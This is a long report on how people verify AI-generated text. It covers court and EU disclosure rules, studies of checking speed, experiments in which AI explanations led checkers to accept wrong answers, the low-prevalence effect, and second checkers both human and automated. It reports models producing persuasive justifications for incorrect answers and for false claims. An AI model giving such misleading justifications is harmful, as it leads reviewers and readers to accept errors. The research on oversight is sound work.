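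- Connecticut's state judges told filers in June 2026 to verify AI-generated citations, authorities and evidence independently, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.
- Another court's rule, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, asks filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

All of these address coverage, but they give much less detail about the quality of the check. The Tenth Circuit wants a person to verify every authority and quotation, which is 100% coverage for two kinds of claim. The quoted wording and the reports include no requirement for a minimum time, a particular method or a record of what the reviewer did. Connecticut's word "independently" comes closest to a standard for quality, since asking the same model whether its citation is real probably wouldn't count as independent.

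This vagueness does little harm when the question is whether a cited case exists, because a competent search usually gives a clear answer. "Reviewed for accuracy" is a much looser requirement. One reviewer might read every cited decision in full, while another might confirm that the case names are real and skim the rest, and both could sign in good faith. A signature may still improve coverage by reminding people of a step they would otherwise skip, but readers can't infer the catch rate from it.

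Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts text that has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control", provided that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the publication. It set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both the duty and the exemption.

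The article doesn't specify what share of the claims the reviewer must check, what evidence they must use or how many errors may remain. An editor who spends five minutes on style and a department that spends a day on facts could both describe their work as human review. A regulator or court might demand more than five minutes, but the article sets no minimum time. Publishers who meet the conditions can omit the AI label, and readers then don't know whether a model wrote the text or how carefully anyone checked it.

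### Reading faster

None of the tests of peer reviewers and proofreaders measured the effect of haste by giving people different amounts of time. The evidence on speed comes from tasks that only partly resemble fact-checking.

The closest study in subject is a University of Central Florida dissertation, *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text* (2026). Flores Cruz gave people AI-generated explanatory passages containing inconsistencies, some internal (the passage contradicts itself) and some external (it conflicts with outside knowledge). In one experiment, participants saw the words at a rate of 100, 300 or 600 a minute. Adults typically read non-fiction at around 240.

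People who read at 100 words a minute detected significantly more of the inconsistencies than those who read at 600. Flores Cruz concludes that slower presentation improved detection, which is true of the share of errors people caught. But the slower readers also had a more liberal response bias, meaning that they were readier to report an error whether or not there was one, and their sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty text from sound text, was no different. This suggests that they may have caught more errors mainly by flagging more text.

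In an invented example, two checkers with the same modest sensitivity (1 on d′, the usual scale, where 0 is guessing) check a text of 100 claims, ten of them wrong. The more cautious checker flags 50% of the wrong claims and 16% of the correct ones, so catches 5 errors and raises about 14 false alarms. The other flags 69% and 31%, so catches about 7 errors and raises about 28 false alarms. An organisation could move from the first result to the second by telling its checkers to query more claims, without giving them extra time.

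A second experiment by Flores Cruz varied whether the passage was attributed to a person, an AI or no one. This made no significant difference to participants' hit rates, sensitivity or response bias, so a "written by AI" label can't be relied on to make people read more critically. In exploratory analyses, reading comprehension and working memory did predict who found the errors.

Even the slowest condition, 100 words a minute, was much faster than fact-checking. It allowed 12 seconds for a 20-word sentence, which is not enough time to open a source. The experiment is good evidence about skimming a draft for contradictions, but it applies to checking the draft's claims only by analogy.

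Radiologists missed more when they read scans faster in a 2015 pilot study, *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*. Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. Major misses rose from 10% of scans to 26.6%.

The study included only five radiologists, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Searching an image for an abnormality also differs from comparing a sentence with a document, and a radiologist can't settle a doubtful shadow by looking it up. Still, the radiologists were experienced and doing their usual work, and their serious misses more than doubled when they worked twice as fast. Fact-checkers may also miss more errors when they work faster.

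The loss probably depends on the kind of claim. Checking whether a report exists takes a minute or two, and an extra ten minutes would add little. Tracing a familiar statistic to its original data may be impossible in two minutes, however skilled the checker is, since the claim about coffee took Klaus Falkenberg 20 minutes. Halving the time for every claim would then do little harm to the easy checks but ruin the difficult ones.

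### Der Spiegel's procedure for urgent work

*Der Spiegel*'s full procedure, in which checkers underline and confirm every statement, takes too long for urgent stories. For those, the department has a reduced procedure in which the checker looks at the source, then plausibility, then the facts, and finally goes through a short list.

Checking the source first is efficient because one decision can settle many claims. If a model's report takes 15 figures from a single document, and that document is out of date or doesn't exist, the checker can send all 15 back at once. If the source is good, the checker still has to compare each figure with it.

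The plausibility step needs more care with model-written text. An experienced checker who knows the subject can tell that a figure is ten times too large, but a misattributed number from the right table will usually be about the right size. Plausibility is therefore a weak test, and a claim that has passed only this test should not count as checked in the coverage figure.

A final checklist helps a hurried checker avoid missing something obvious. For model-written text, it could include the headline or summary, every direct quotation, every person's name and any number that appears more than once. These items are quick to find on the page, and misquotations, wrong headlines and wrong numbers were among the most common errors that sources found in newspapers.

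### A budget for 100 claims

Suppose one checker has eight hours to check a model-written report with 100 claims. That allows an average of 4.8 minutes per claim. At $30 an hour, the average rate in the 2018 survey, the work costs $240, or $2.40 per claim.

The checker could instead spend two minutes on each of 80 easy claims and 20 minutes on each of 16 difficult ones. This also takes eight hours (160 minutes plus 320), but it leaves four difficult claims unchecked, which reduces coverage from 100% under the first plan to 96%.

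Splitting the time evenly covers more claims, but whether it leaves fewer errors depends on where the errors are and how many more the checker misses when hurrying. The comparison below assumes that ten claims are wrong. It also assumes that a checker who spends 4.8 minutes on each claim catches 85% of the errors in easy claims but only 30% of those in difficult ones, and that one who spends 20 minutes catches 80% of the errors in the difficult claims they reach. These catch rates are illustrative, as no study has measured them.

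| Errors in easy and difficult claims | Catch rate for easy claims at two minutes | Errors left by the even split | Errors left by the uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy, 6 difficult | 80% | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 easy, 6 difficult | 60% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 8 easy, 2 difficult | 80% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 8 easy, 2 difficult | 60% | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The uneven split does better in three of the four cases, and clearly better when errors are concentrated in difficult claims, as they seem to be in AI agents' research papers. The even split does better when most errors are in easy claims and two minutes is too short to catch them reliably.

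Two minutes is a plausible limit for checking a simple claim, since FEVER's annotators worked to a similar limit and probably caught about 90% of the false claims. But they usually had the right page open. A checker who has to find the source first may use up the two minutes before comparing it with the claim.

An organisation can learn which row it is in by timing a few dozen checks and recording the type of claim each error was in. It should also expect some claims to move between the groups. For example, a date that looks easy to check may have three conflicting sources. A checker with a strict two-minute limit will then have to approve the date or leave it open. It is better to leave it open, with a note to return to it if time remains.

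### Which claims should come first

Sorting claims by difficulty says how long each one needs, but not which four to leave out. For that, the checker needs a rough estimate of how much harm a claim would do if it were wrong, and how likely it is to be wrong. Dividing by the time gives the value of a check:

value per minute = chance the claim is wrong × catch rate × harm if wrong ÷ minutes needed

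Here is how three claims might compare, using invented numbers and an arbitrary scale for harm:

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Catch rate | Harm | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year a company was founded | 5% | 90% | 1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| A market figure on which a recommendation depends | 20% | 80% | 20 | 20 | 0.16 |
| The maximum dose of a medicine | 2% | 90% | 500 | 2 | 4.5 |

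The dose is the first claim to check because of the harm an error could cause, even though it is the least likely of the three to be wrong. It would still come first if the estimate of harm were ten times too high, so the guesses don't need to be precise. The market figure comes next, although it takes 20 minutes to check and the founding year takes only two.

An error does the most harm when someone will act on the claim before anyone can correct it, as with a dose, a payment or a legal deadline. Errors in accusations against named people also rank high, since a later correction may not repair the damage. So do errors in figures that other parts of the text depend on. If a model calculates five forecasts from one wrong population figure, checking the arithmetic of each forecast won't reveal the error.

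The likelihood of error is harder to judge, and how odd a sentence sounds is a poor guide. Better signs are:

- The claim attributes something to a source, especially if the model had only a summary of that source.
- A number has moved from one document to another, or the model has calculated it.
- The fact is obscure and follows no pattern, like the date of birth of someone little known.
- The fact changes often, such as who holds an office or what a product costs.
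- The claim is a superlative, such as "the second-largest", or a statistic that everyone repeats and nobody sources.

These signs come from the kinds of error described earlier, and no one has tested them as a ranking. An organisation that records its errors should replace them after a few months with signs drawn from that record. It should also require checks on some claims, such as doses and accusations, whatever their score, because a checker under pressure can persuade themselves that the chance of error is small.

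In the first row of the budget table, the four claims left unchecked at the end of the day contain an average of 1.2 of the 3.0 remaining errors, although they are only 4% of the text. Cutting them would leave about 1.8 errors without any more checking. If they have to stay, the checker should mark them as unchecked and tell whoever is responsible for the text, who can then find another hour and twenty minutes to check them or publish knowing which claims are unverified.

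## What to show and tell the checker

A checker can spend several minutes on one claim before opening the right source. Software can save time by showing the source, an extract from it or an AI model's opinion next to the claim, but people catch far fewer errors with some of these than with others.

### An article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian national science agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of help in an experiment with 162 members of the American public. The researchers used a model to fill in five fields, such as where the study took place and what it found, for each of three news articles about threatened animals. Participants judged whether each of the 15 answers was right. The model's answers were all correct, so the researchers also used it to generate plausible wrong ones, such as Alberta, Canada, as the location of a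 study in Scotland. On average, 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each kind of help. One group could open the full article as a searchable PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs that search software ranked closest in wording to the answer. The last group saw an AI model's explanation of the answer and had no access to the article.

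| Average | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The times cover only correct judgments. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and the three groups were about equally confident. But people who saw the AI explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were right. A manager who looked only at speed, accuracy and confidence would miss this problem and probably choose the explanations, which cut the time by 45%.

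### The catch rates behind similar accuracy

The published averages are enough to derive a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for each group. The derivation assumes that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. If *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of correct answers that people rejected, then:

accuracy = 0.3*c* + 0.7(1 − *f*)

acceptance = 0.3(1 − *c*) + 0.7(1 − *f*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *f*, and adding them removes *c*:

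*c* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

*f* = 1 − (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) ÷ 1.4

For the full article, *c* is (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 74%. The same calculation for the other groups gives these results:

| Derived from the averages | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Errors missed per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
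| Correct answers rejected per 100 | 6 | 11 | 1 |

People who saw explanations missed about three times as many errors as people who saw passages. The explanation group's overall accuracy was nearly as good because they rarely rejected a correct answer, and 70% of the answers were correct, so accepting every answer would have given 70% accuracy.

If the true share were 28% or 32% rather than the assumed 30%, no derived catch rate would change by more than about two percentage points. Irons and colleagues also analysed the wrong answers separately, and the groups came out in the same order. The explanation group did significantly worse than the article group, by 1.18 standard deviations, and worse than the passage group by 1.78. To fit those results, the derived catch rates would need a standard deviation between participants of 20 to 30 percentage points, which is plausible when each person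 saw only four or five wrong answers.

Accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rare. If 5% of the answers had been wrong and catch and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, the explanation group would have been the most accurate, at 95%, compared with 90% for the article group and 84% for the passage group. But the explanation group would still have missed three of every five errors. Organisations comparing tools should therefore measure catch rates and false-alarm rates separately.

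If five of every 100 incoming claims are wrong, a checker using the passages would catch about four of them but also reject about 15 correct claims. The researchers speculate that people rejected an answer when the passages weren't enough to confirm it. A "not ascertainable" mark, like *Der Spiegel*'s, would let a checker ask for more of the document in that situation without calling the claim wrong.

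### Where the explanations did most harm

In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues found that the effect of each kind of help depended on the type of answer. For simple answers, such as a location, accuracy was about the same with all three kinds of help. For answers that combined several parts of the article, such as a list of threats or the main finding, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. The full-article group also did better than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

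Misleading summaries and omissions are among the errors that checkers find hardest to see, and the faster tools help least with them. A checker who sees only a passage from the source can confirm a name or a date, but can't tell whether a summary left out something important from the rest of the source.

The 41% is not a general catch rate for people who use AI explanations, because the researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including those they knew were wrong. The model sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. They had told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. Participants therefore had reason to expect an honest assessment, but often got only arguments for the answer. The model was also small. A stronger model asked neutrally to look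 for errors would probably have exposed many of them.

Even so, something similar can easily happen in an office, because asking a chatbot to explain why a sentence in its draft is right is also asking for a justification.

The participants were not professionals and had little at stake. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who curate data for a living may be less inclined to accept a model's explanation. But the researchers discarded a participant's answers on any article whose supporting material the participant had hardly opened, so the results are for people who looked at what they were given, and not every employee would do that.

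### Arguments for both sides

An earlier experiment found a similar problem with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 members of the public to judge 20 claims each. Half of the claims were false, and their writers had tried to make them hard to verify. Each group of 16 people saw different material. One group saw only the claim, for example, and another also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, as a search engine might supply.

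The researchers then separated the claims for which ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict (78% of them) from those for which it was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
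| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), but they took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1.0 minute with explanations. When the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which deserved more attention. Many commented that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject.

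Showing arguments for both sides made people less likely to follow ChatGPT when it was wrong. It also removed much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right, because people had to choose between a sound argument and a persuasive false one. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim just restated it, while its argument against gave his correct rank, fifth. A reader with no source had no good way to choose between them. Weighting the two columns by how often ChatGPT was right gives an overall accuracy of about 69% for arguments on both sides, which is no improvement on the passages.

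Current models are much better than GPT-3.5, which strengthens the case for using their verdicts. With the accuracies in the table, once the model is right about more than 70% of the claims, people who see explanations do better overall than people who read passages, and their advantage grows as the model improves. For quick, low-stakes questions, following a good model may be sensible. But a person who nearly always agrees with the model's verdict adds little to a verification layer, because the remaining errors are the model's own.

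The ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. When some of that evidence was missing, both ChatGPT's verdicts and people's judgments were less accurate, so a poor search can mislead the person and the model at the same time.

### Evidence in the same window

A larger, more recent experiment had more encouraging results. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 members of the public eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a model's verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain.

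People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Explaining the verdict or the uncertainty did not significantly change these rates. People used 39% of the wrong verdicts when they had an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they had one of the uncertainty and 36% when they had neither.

The most likely reason explanations did so much more harm in the CSIRO experiment is that they replaced the article. In this experiment, participants could open the evidence with one click, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study where the evidence was behind links to other websites and people clicked at least one link only 22–28% of the time.

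The comparison is imperfect because "do more research" is an easy answer for a participant who never has to do any, and a checker with a deadline may be less willing to choose it. Explanations also made people less likely to open all the evidence. Among those with an explanation, 55–57% did so, compared with 83% of those without one. The results of Si and colleagues suggest that an explanation can mislead people even when they have passages beside it. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, accuracy was 43% with both and 54% with passages alone. But those groups had only 16 people each, so the larger experiment deserves more weight.

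In one study, researchers removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were. Some treated statistics as a good sign. This would be a bad habit for someone checking AI agents' research papers, where wrong numbers are usually real numbers in the wrong place. Checkers need to see who published a document and when, as well as what it says.

Other types of explanation seem to have the same problem. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), highlighting the words that most influenced a model's verdict does little to help people judge claims and can lead them to follow demonstrably wrong advice.

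### What is known about professionals

No one appears to have repeated these experiments with professional fact-checkers or journalists. The closest work is *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study in which fact-checkers described what they need from automated tools. Several found confidence scores unhelpful because a percentage has little to do with how they judge whether evidence is reliable. A score like those in *Der Spiegel*'s prototype can help checkers decide which statements to check first, but they still need the evidence behind the score.

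What professionals say they want in interviews may not make them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested displays for people who review AI agents' work. Their new design showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

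### When teachers reviewed an AI's grades

The best evidence on whether professionals defer to an AI comes from teaching. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was either too harsh, because four of the student's five answers were right and the fair grade was 8, or too lenient, because only one was right and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the grade, and then asked the teacher to grade the exercise.

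The study measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points.

| Proposed grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the grade was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if teachers thought the grade came from an AI. That figure is adjusted for differences between the teachers, such as age, experience and subject. The unadjusted difference between the averages is about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

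Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Teachers' ratings of the grader's ability fit this explanation, but the teachers gave them after grading and may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

The difference between the labels mattered less than the amount of error that remained under both. The exercise listed which answers were right and which were wrong, so working out the fair grade took only simple arithmetic. Yet on average, between about half and two thirds of the original error remained. Some teachers may reasonably have weighted the answers differently or given credit for effort, so not all of this is oversight failure. But the proposed grade evidently influenced teachers strongly, even when it was attributed to a colleague.

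The business school's article emphasises that younger, more highly educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper is more cautious, because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers. The finding is still a reason not to assume that an employee who is good with technology will check more critically.

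The experiment seems to conflict with Flores Cruz's finding that an AI label made no significant difference to how well readers detected errors, but the tasks were different. Flores Cruz's readers had to notice that something in a passage was wrong, while the teachers already had the facts and had to decide whether to overrule someone's judgment. A label may therefore matter more when checkers review a verdict than when they read a draft.

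### When errors become rare

As models make fewer errors, each remaining error may become harder for a checker to catch. In visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people's miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

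The total number of misses still fell. Out of 1,000 images, people would miss 35 targets if 500 images contained one, and 3 if only 10 did. Similarly, a better model should leave fewer errors in the finished text even if its checker becomes less reliable. But errors in the finished text will then fall by a smaller proportion than errors in the draft, and the checker will contribute less to the improvement.

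*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that even trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to the low-prevalence effect. The main cause appears to be a change in how much evidence people require before they say a target is present, rather than a loss of the ability to recognise one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people demand more evidence as targets become rarer, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

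Mind wandering may also be part of the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to lapses of attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

People often miss rare types of target even when targets in general are fairly common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may have missed some rare items because those items were harder to see or less familiar. If the same thing happens with text, a checker who regularly finds wrong dates could still miss the first invented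 quotation in months.

### Has anyone shown this for text?

The 29 publications in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters. None tested people checking factual claims in prose.

The closest experiments used news headlines. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, randomly assigned people to a news feed in which most headlines were true or one in which most were false. People made more and faster errors on whichever kind was less common, so those who had seen mostly true headlines were more likely to believe a false one. A later version, *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, reports the same pattern in a repeat experiment that paid people for accuracy. In simulated office work, cyberattacks hidden among ordinary emails were also more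 likely to succeed when they were rarer.

The effect therefore seems to extend to reading short texts at a glance, but nobody has shown it for a checker who compares each claim with a source. Opening the source should weaken the effect, because a 2013 date in the source contradicts a 2014 date in the draft however many correct dates the checker has already seen. But a checker who expects every claim to be right may read the source less carefully or stop opening it.

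The predicted effect may depend on feedback. In many visual search experiments, people learn after each answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, they nearly always learn that they were right to say "nothing there", so they become more reluctant to report a target. Several studies found that the effect disappeared without feedback, and in some classification tasks it reversed, with people starting to count borderline cases as targets. Checkers often get little feedback, so an organisation can't simply apply Wolfe's figures to them. Months without a complaint may affect a checker in the same way as laboratory feedback, but this is untested.

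People do seem to relax when AI tools make fewer errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an AI agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but people may not stay alert for long after seeing a failure.

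About 30% of the answers were wrong in the CSIRO experiment, and half of the claims or verdicts were wrong in the other two. Someone checking a good model's draft may see one error in 50 claims, so the catch rates above, 74% and 81%, are more likely to be too high than too low for that job, unless professional skill makes up the difference.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven simple remedies for missed rare targets that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

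### Source first, verdict afterwards

No study has tested a complete checking screen for model-written text, but the experiments support a sensible order for each claim:

1. The screen shows the claim beside the source document, with the publisher, the date and the most relevant passage highlighted.
2. The checker marks the claim right, wrong or not ascertainable, and records the words in the source that settled it.
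3. The software then reveals any AI verdict. If it disagrees with the checker's mark, the checker goes back to the source.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is an established way to reduce over-reliance. Researchers call it cognitive forcing. It keeps most of the value of the AI's verdict, which can still reveal an error the checker missed. But it takes longer, because the checker has to read the source even when the AI is right. An organisation without time to do this for every claim could reserve it for those that would do the most harm if wrong.

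The instruction to the model should ask whether the source supports the claim and require a quotation, rather than ask why the claim is correct. The checker should also know what the instruction was. Participants in the CSIRO experiment thought they were reading an assessment, and nothing on the screen indicated that they weren't.

A highlighted passage is enough to check many names, dates and single figures, if it makes clear what the figure measures. If a claim summarises a document, the checker needs the whole document and enough time to read the relevant parts. For example, "The trial found the treatment safe" may match a sentence in the document's summary, while a table several pages later lists serious side effects. Software that searches for wording similar to the claim is likely to find the sentence and miss the table. Even short claims that summarise a document therefore belong with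 the difficult claims in the budget for 100 claims.

### A reason for every pass

*Der Spiegel*'s checkers have to give a source when they correct a statement, but they mark a correct statement with just a tick. A tick is quick to make, and it looks the same whether the checker spent ten minutes on the source or never opened it.

Recording a reason for each pass would make that difference visible. The reason should be specific enough for someone else to confirm in a few seconds, such as "page 12, table 3, 2025 column, patients not abscesses" rather than "matches source". To write it, the checker has to establish what the number refers to. A manager can also sample these reasons when a checker keeps returning manuscripts without corrections, as happened with those by Claas Relotius.

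At 20 seconds a claim, the notes for 100 claims would take 33 minutes of an eight-hour day. None of the experiments measured whether writing notes catches enough errors to be worth the time, so an organisation should try it on part of the work first. The checker has to write the reason in their own words, because if software fills it in and the checker only approves it, the note becomes another AI explanation to accept.

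What managers tell checkers about the draft may also matter. Saying "The model is 98% accurate" encourages checkers to expect no errors. Managers can describe the same record as "Reports of this length usually contain about four errors, and last month most were figures attached to the wrong year," which gives checkers something to look for. This second wording is untested and could produce more false alarms. It should also be true, because checkers who search for errors that aren't there will eventually stop believing the number.

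## When to add a second checker, human or automated

Two people who check the same text separately should catch more errors than one, because an error survives only if both miss it. If their catch rates are d₁ and d₂, and one checker's misses have nothing to do with the other's, then:

combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

If their misses are independent, two checkers who each catch 70% of wrong claims would both miss 9% (30% of 30%), so together they would catch 91%. In a text with ten wrong claims, adding the second checker would cut the average number missed from 3 to 0.9.

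### When both miss the same errors

In practice, checkers' misses are often related. If two people had checked the sentence about coffee by counting articles in *Der Spiegel*'s archive, both would have found 29 and passed it. This is a shared miss, an error that two checkers overlook for the same reason.

Suppose that 15% of errors are invisible to both checkers, and that each still catches 70% of all errors. Each must then catch 0.70 ÷ 0.85, or about 82%, of the visible ones, and miss the other 18%. Together they catch:

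0.85 × (1 − 0.18 × 0.18) ≈ 82%

The text with ten wrong claims now still has 1.8 of them after checking, twice as many as the simple formula predicts. A third checker with the same blind spot would raise the combined catch rate only to about 85%, and adding more such checkers would not raise it above that.

In this example, the second checker catches 70% of all errors but only 41% of those the first one missed. The 41% measures the benefit of paying for a second check.

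False alarms add up as well. If two checkers each wrongly flag 5% of the correct claims, independently, together they will flag almost 10%. Ignoring any flag that only one checker raises would remove nearly all the false alarms, but it would also miss more errors. If each checker independently catches 70% of the errors, both will flag only 49%, fewer than one checker would catch alone.

### Two people copying the same data

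Systematic reviews in medicine combine all the studies on a question. Researchers who write them have tested second checkers on data extraction, the step of copying results from each study into a table. This work resembles fact-checking because the person doing it has to find the right number in the right document and understand what it measures.

*Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions* describes a review whose researchers made the simple mistake of swapping the hospital admissions in one trial's treatment and control groups. Correcting this changed the estimated relative risk of admission for heart failure from 0.73 to 0.78, so the treatment looked slightly less effective. The researchers hadn't reported having a second person extract the data.

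In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (2025), Tang, Wang and colleagues asked 100 people to extract data on adverse outcomes from clinical trials, then had the results cross-checked. The preprint, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), describes the participants as postgraduate students.

| Error rate, counted by trial | Before cross-checking | After cross-checking |
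|---|---|---|
| Trials of drugs | 64.65% | 44.88% |
| Trials of other treatments | 59.90% | 39.54% |

Cross-checking removed about a third of the errors by this measure. It may have removed a larger share of individual mistakes, if a trial counted as wrong until every mistake in it had been corrected. If two people each get 65% of trials wrong, they will both be wrong on about 42% of them by chance alone, so the high remaining rate doesn't prove that the students shared blind spots. Tang and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a third extraction, but training the first two people better might be a cheaper way to start.

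An earlier study, *Comparison of single versus double data extraction* by Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, compared two methods that both used two people. In "single" extraction, one reviewer extracted the data and a second verified it. In "double" extraction, two reviewers worked independently and then resolved their differences. The study therefore tested whether the second reviewer should see the first one's answers, not whether two people do better than one.

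*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reports that independent work produced fewer errors but took 49 minutes longer on average. The difference in errors was 21.7%, which the review calls a relative difference in its tables and a risk difference in its text. The gain would be smaller if the figure is relative. The underlying study covered only 30 trials. One reviewer produced its answer key and an experienced statistician verified it, so the key may have contained errors too.

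A plausible reason for the result is that a verifier who sees a completed table looks to confirm its numbers. The Greek teachers similarly left their grades too close to the proposed 5 out of 10. But the extra accuracy made little difference to the conclusions. In all six meta-analyses in the Buscemi study, both methods produced combined estimates close to those from the answer key. Mathes and colleagues therefore suggest reserving independent double extraction for the data that a review's conclusions depend on.

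A more experienced second checker doesn't necessarily make fewer errors. In a study by Horton and colleagues that the same review summarises, error rates were 24% to 28% whatever people's experience, although the least experienced were generally slower. Better tools may save checkers some time. In *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues tested software that links each extracted item to its place in the study. It would suit a checker who has to cite a source for every claim they approve.

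### A second reader for every record

The Immune Epitope Database, an American public resource for immunologists, employs trained curators who read scientific papers and enter the results in a structured form. A second curator reviews each record and returns it with comments until the two agree. Salimi, Edwards and colleagues (2020) examined 97 of these reviews in *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* and reported that the second curator had found issues in 72 of the papers, or 74%.

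Of the 192 issues, 102 were curation errors, 74 were data that the first curator had left out, 10 were typos and 6 were duplicates. The curators had completed eight weeks of training and still averaged about two issues per paper. Some of the issues were harmless, and many of the errors only broke one of the database's own rules.

A second reader needs the original document to catch omissions like these 74. Someone who received only the finished record could compare each entry with its source but would have no reason to look for a missing experiment.

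Reviewing and revising took 16% of the curators' total effort, compared with 27% for entering the data. The team considered replacing some reviews with spot checks, since some curators made fewer errors and simple papers were more often curated without any. They decided against this because it would add another layer of supervision and lower the quality of the data. That decision is sensible for an organisation whose drafts average two errors each, but it would be harder to defend if only one draft in 50 had an error.

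As with corrections at *Der Spiegel*, these counts can't give a catch rate, because nobody knows what both readers missed.

### What automated checkers catch now

Software can check every claim in a text for much less than a second person would cost. The table gives recent catch rates and false alarms.

| Checker | Task | Catch rate | False alarms among correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Compare claims with a supplied document | 77% | 18% |
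| One of its models alone | Same | 67% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Trace numbers in AI agents' papers | 64% | 5% |
| Rule-based program | Same | 87% | 51% |
| GPT-5 checker | Find mistakes in research papers | 60% | Not measured |

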